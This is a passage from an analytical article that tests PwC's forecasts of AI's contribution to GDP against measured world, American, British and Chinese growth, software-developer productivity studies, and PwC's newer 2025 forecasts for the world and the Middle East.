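PwC has had a commercial reason to keep using its old forecasts. After ChatGPT launched, its consulting arm, Strategy&, used them to introduce its advice to the Saudi government, which included setting up an AI-powered "nerve center" and investing through the sovereign wealth fund. Strategy& presented generative AI as a turning point but left the 2018 forecasts unchanged and listed separate amounts for generative AI beside them ($12.2 billion for Saudi Arabia and $5.3 billion for the UAE).

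### Are such figures any use for planning?

PwC's forecasts can be useful to governments even if they are inaccurate, because many decisions don't depend on an accurate number. Saudi Arabia wanted about $20 billion of AI investment by 2030. Even a tenth of PwC's Saudi forecast would be $13.5 billion of extra output a year, so the plan could look sensible even if PwC was badly wrong. A breakdown by industry can also help a government decide where to run its first trials, as the UAE did with its own estimates. In 2021, Egypt's AI council reasonably used the forecast gap with the Gulf as a reason to do better.

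PwC's study doesn't show what any particular policy would achieve. PwC says the $320 billion reflects what the region was already doing in 2018, and that the gain could be larger if governments did more, but it doesn't say how much larger or which measures would help. The study would therefore be almost no help to a finance minister choosing between training programmes and data centres. It also doesn't show how much of the $13.5 billion in the example above depended on the $20 billion of investment.

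Turning the forecast into a target makes this worse. PwC's caveat that other forces could hide or inflate the gain matters greatly in economies that depend on oil. Saudi GDP could jump in 2030 because of an oil boom, or fall even if AI had the effect PwC forecast, and officials would have no simple way to tell whether AI had added the predicted 12.4%.

Surveys of companies are a more modest alternative. In PwC's *Saudi Arabia's AI maturity is rising* (2026), 60% of Saudi respondents reported large improvements in employee productivity from AI, compared with 46% worldwide. But they put the return on their AI spending at about 30%, below the global average of 37%. This is weak evidence, because there were only 35 Saudi respondents, all senior staff judging their own companies. But a government could repeat such a survey every year with a bigger sample to see whether the answers change.

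## How does measured growth compare so far?

Measured growth so far looks more like PwC's baseline, which assumed no additional AI, than its AI forecast. Outside the pandemic, the world economy has grown at about the baseline pace. American productivity growth has sped up since the start of 2023, but by less than PwC's timetable required. China, which PwC expected to gain most, has grown more slowly than even the baseline PwC set for it.

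Measured growth cannot prove the forecast wrong. PwC predicted how much larger GDP would be than in a world that stopped adopting AI, and nobody can observe that world. If world GDP grows by 3% in a year, AI may have added nothing, or it may have added one percentage point when growth would otherwise have been 2%. But PwC also predicted when and where the gains would arrive, and those predictions are easier to check.

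### World growth

World GDP grew about 2.7% a year from 2016 to 2024, according to World Bank data in constant dollars at market exchange rates. PwC's totals imply 3.0% a year without the additional AI and 4.0% with it. At the actual growth rate, PwC's $75 trillion for 2016 would have become about $93 trillion by 2024, compared with $95 trillion at a steady 3.0% and $103 trillion at 4.0%.

The pandemic accounts for most of the shortfall against the baseline. World GDP fell by about 3% in 2020 and rebounded by about 6% in 2021, so growth over the two years was only about half the usual amount. Growth averaged close to 3% a year in the three years before and the three years after.

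Holding PwC to a steady 4.0% a year would be unfair, because it expected AI adoption to start slowly and speed up around 2021 or 2022. But growth from 2022 to 2024 was no faster than from 2017 to 2019. To reach $129.7 trillion by 2030, the world economy would have to grow by nearly 6% a year from 2024, a pace it has matched in recent decades only in the 2021 rebound. Even PwC's baseline now requires growth of about 3.5% a year.

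Growth of 3% could still include a modest contribution from AI, since PwC's baseline may already contain part of the AI gain.

### American productivity and PwC's timetable

PwC expected North America to see productivity gains "almost immediately", with their effect on GDP peaking around 2025. It forecast a 6.7% effect in 2030, after the peak, so the effect in 2025 should have been at least as large. Spread over the nine years from 2016, 6.7% is about 0.7% of extra output a year.

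The official data appear at first to fit the forecast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth at 2.2% a year over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. That is the same 0.7 points above the rate of about 1.5% in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019.

The timing of growth fits PwC's forecast less well. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* gives average US productivity growth of 2.0% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, before the Bureau revised its data upwards. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* gives 2.7% a year for the part of that period from the start of 2023. Together these figures imply growth of only about 1.4% a year before 2023, no better than in the previous cycle, although PwC expected North America's gains to be growing quickly in those years. Growth then picked up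 within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it, so something other than generative AI probably started the upturn.

If AI caused all American productivity growth above 1.5% a year since the start of 2023, which is a generous assumption, it would have raised productivity by about 4% by the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly 60% of the effect PwC expected.

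The newest figures show no further acceleration. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6% in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Quarterly rates vary widely and the Bureau often revises them, so the yearly figure is the better guide. Weak hiring may also be holding productivity back, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), which is another reason not to treat the figure as a measure of AI's effect.

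PwC's forecast fits the manufacturing data less well. PwC expected AI to raise productivity more in capital-intensive industries such as manufacturing than in others. But American manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, according to The Productivity Institute, and it rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Whatever the cause, most of the growth in American productivity has come from other industries.

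PwC used Britain to represent northern Europe, where it expected AI to add only 2.3% to GDP through productivity. British output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly faster than in the United States, according to official data reported in *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026). A fifth of the rise came from people working fewer hours, and British statisticians have just changed how they count hours in a way that raises measured growth. Since 2019, British output per hour has risen by 8.8%, much less than in the United States.

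These totals can't show how much of the growth is due to AI. The OECD forecast mentioned earlier would look right if AI explained the entire 0.7-point improvement between the two American business cycles, while Daron Acemoglu's much lower forecast would look right if AI explained a tenth of it.

### China and North America

The table compares actual growth with the growth needed to reach PwC's implied 2030 baselines ($26.8 trillion for China and $25.5 trillion for North America) and its totals with AI. The actual figures are approximations, calculated by applying official growth rates to each region's 2016 GDP.

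| | China | North America |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2016 | $11.5 trillion | $20.3 trillion |
| GDP in 2024, at 2016 prices | $17.5 trillion | $24.7 trillion |
| Actual growth per year, 2016–2024 | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Growth per year in PwC's baseline, 2016–2030 | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Growth per year with PwC's AI gain, 2016–2030 | 8.0% | 2.6% |

China would have to grow by more than 7% a year from 2024 to reach PwC's 2030 baseline, and by almost 12% a year to reach the total with AI. Its official growth rate has been around 5%. North America had almost reached its 2030 baseline by 2024, and would reach PwC's total with AI if it grew by 2.8% a year.

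The evidence doesn't show that AI has worked in America and failed in China. The United States was already growing by about 2.4% a year between 2016 and 2022, before most firms had used generative AI, so PwC's baseline for North America was probably too low. Its baseline for China may assume a rising yuan, which would increase the dollar value of Chinese output without any extra production. The table is a test of the growth rates PwC assumed before it added AI, and they were wrong in both regions by about as much as the AI effect it was trying to estimate in North America.

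This matters for the best-known part of the forecast, that China would gain $7.0 trillion. Even if AI did raise Chinese GDP by 26.1%, that would add fewer dollars to a smaller economy. If China grew by 4.5% a year from 2024, its GDP would be about $23 trillion in 2030, and 26.1% of that is $6.0 trillion, about $1 trillion less than PwC forecast.

### Building data centres and using AI

Much of AI's visible effect on US growth comes from investment in building it. GDP counts a computer as investment when a company buys it, whether or not the computer proves useful. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, and spending on software at 9.6%.

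The data-centre boom adds less to GDP than companies spend on it, partly because some of the equipment is imported. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians count the full cost of a data centre as investment and then subtract whatever came from abroad. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by $4 billion. Rainey notes that a surge in imports of chips and similar goods held back growth in the third quarter, and that data centres crowded out home building, which shrank at a rate of 3.3%.

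Most of the $15.7 trillion in PwC's forecast would come after the data centres are built, when hospitals and shops use AI to produce more or better things. A data centre that nobody uses would raise GDP during construction and then add nothing. The investment boom is some evidence of AI's benefit, because it shows that companies expect large gains, but spending on the machines doesn't prove that those gains will follow.

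### What happens inside software firms

Software is a good place to look for early gains, since programmers adopted AI quickly and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, then compared how their output changed.

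Developers saved 40% more changes to their code with the first generation of AI tools, which complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140% with the second generation, agents that work alongside the programmer, and 180% with the third, agents that work on their own. The gains shrank as the work moved towards a finished product. MIT Sloan reports increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases.

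Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula illustrates how much this matters. Let A be the work that AI speeds up and H the work that people still do, with equal weight on each:

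output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If A rises by 180% and H stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even if A became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. On these assumptions, better coding tools alone would add almost nothing more, and large further gains would have to come from speeding up the human part.

The study is also a small test of the larger of PwC's two channels, consumption, in which better products attract new firms and consumers buy more. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. This early result is discouraging for the consumption channel, though apps are an unusual market because many are free and people have limited time to spend on their phones. Cheaper medical care or housing might attract more demand.

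Quartz (2026) describes limits to these findings. The data cover public code and app stores, but not software that companies write for their own use. Downloads and ratings measure quality only indirectly. Autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so some of the code in the study may have reached customers later. Quartz also describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which developers using AI believed they had worked 20% faster but had taken 19% longer. METR later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools, but considered them unreliable. Even if newer tools do save time, the trial suggests that people are poor judges of how much, which is a reason for caution about estimates based on their own reports.

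Large gains in software alone would not produce the growth PwC forecast. If an industry makes up 2% of the economy and its output rises by 30%, GDP rises by about 0.6%. PwC's forecast requires similar improvements in much larger industries, many of which have more human bottlenecks than software does.

### Late gains and free products

Defenders of the forecast can plausibly reply that the gains are late. New technologies often take years to pay off because firms have to reorganise before they benefit, and AI models have improved greatly since PwC made its forecast. But PwC had already allowed for a slow start in most regions, though not in North America, where it expected early gains and a peak around 2025. If the gains arrive in the 2030s, PwC will have been right about AI's potential but wrong about the timing. Its slow-adoption scenario, with a gain of $11.2 trillion, would then be the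 closest match.

Another reply is that GDP misses much of what AI gives people. A free chatbot's answer to a medical question may be worth a lot to the person asking, but it adds little to GDP unless somebody pays for it or advertises on it. If AI makes a product better at the same price, GDP rises only if statisticians adjust for the improvement. They do this for some goods, such as computers, but it is much harder for a school lesson or a doctor's appointment. The point is especially serious for health and education, the sector where PwC expected the largest percentage gain.

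Free benefits that GDP doesn't count are a better defence of AI than of the forecast, because PwC chose to express the gain as GDP and governments have repeated it that way. If most of the benefit turns out to be free, people may be better off by trillions of dollars, but finance ministries may not get the tax revenue and export earnings they might expect from a 14% larger economy.

### Is "Value in Motion" a revision?

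PwC's 2025 forecast, "Value in Motion", is for up to 15 percentage points of extra growth from AI by 2035. That is close to the 14% it forecast for 2030, but the definitions are too different to treat the new forecast as the old one moved back by five years.

According to PwC's method document, *Value in motion*, the new study reports growth relative to the 2023 economy, in 2022 dollars. The 2017 study reported a percentage of projected 2030 GDP. Suppose the world economy would otherwise grow by 30% between 2023 and 2035, from 100 to 130. Adding 15 points would bring it to 145, which is 11.5% above the baseline of 130. Under the 2017 definition, that would be a smaller gain than the 14% forecast then.

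This time, PwC also cut baseline growth by 20% in every country to avoid counting AI twice, a problem it had left unresolved in 2017. It based the 20% on a 2011 paper. This is more careful, but it makes AI's stated contribution larger than the gain over an ordinary growth forecast. If an economy would normally grow by 40%, the cut reduces this to 32%. Adding 15 points for AI gives 47%, only seven points more than the ordinary forecast.

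The new forecast also has a far wider range of outcomes than the 2017 one, in which the lowest of PwC's four results was more than two thirds of the highest. In PwC's less optimistic new scenarios the gain falls to 8% or 1%, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI could boost global GDP by 15 per cent by 2035* (2025). The range comes largely from how much PwC assumed productivity would rise at firms that adopt AI, which was 33% in the best scenario, 17% in the middle one and 1% in the worst. The best scenario therefore assumes that adopting firms across the economy gain about as much in productivity as the GitHub developers did in releases. In the example above, the middle scenario's 8 points would only restore the growth that PwC had removed.

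For the Middle East, PwC's *Strategic AI adoption and climate resilience could add US$232 billion* (2025) gives an AI gain of up to 8.3% by 2035, compared with 11% by 2030 in the 2018 study of the Gulf states and Egypt. This isn't a straightforward cut either, since the method and the definition of the gain have changed. It also comes with a large deduction for climate damage:

- PwC expects the region's economy to grow by 41.8% by 2035 in its business-as-usual case.
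- Damage from heat, floods and water shortages takes away 13.9 percentage points, which leaves growth of 27.9% and an economy of $4.57 trillion.
- In the best scenario, with widespread AI adoption and strong climate action, the economy reaches $4.68 trillion.

The best scenario is therefore only $110 billion above the climate-adjusted baseline. A gain of 8.3% should be worth about $300 billion even measured against today's $3.57 trillion economy, so something else in that scenario must cost the region nearly $200 billion. The likely cause is the shift away from fossil fuels, because PwC included losses on "stranded assets", such as oil facilities that close early. The $232 billion in the title is the gap between PwC's best and worst scenarios, not an estimate of what AI would add.

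PwC based the climate deduction on a 2024 paper in *Nature*, which the journal later retracted. In December 2025, PwC added a note saying that it was waiting for the revised paper before deciding whether to change its figures. A different deduction would change the regional totals, including the $4.68 trillion, but PwC pointed out that the differences between the three scenarios would stay the same because the deduction applies equally to all of them.
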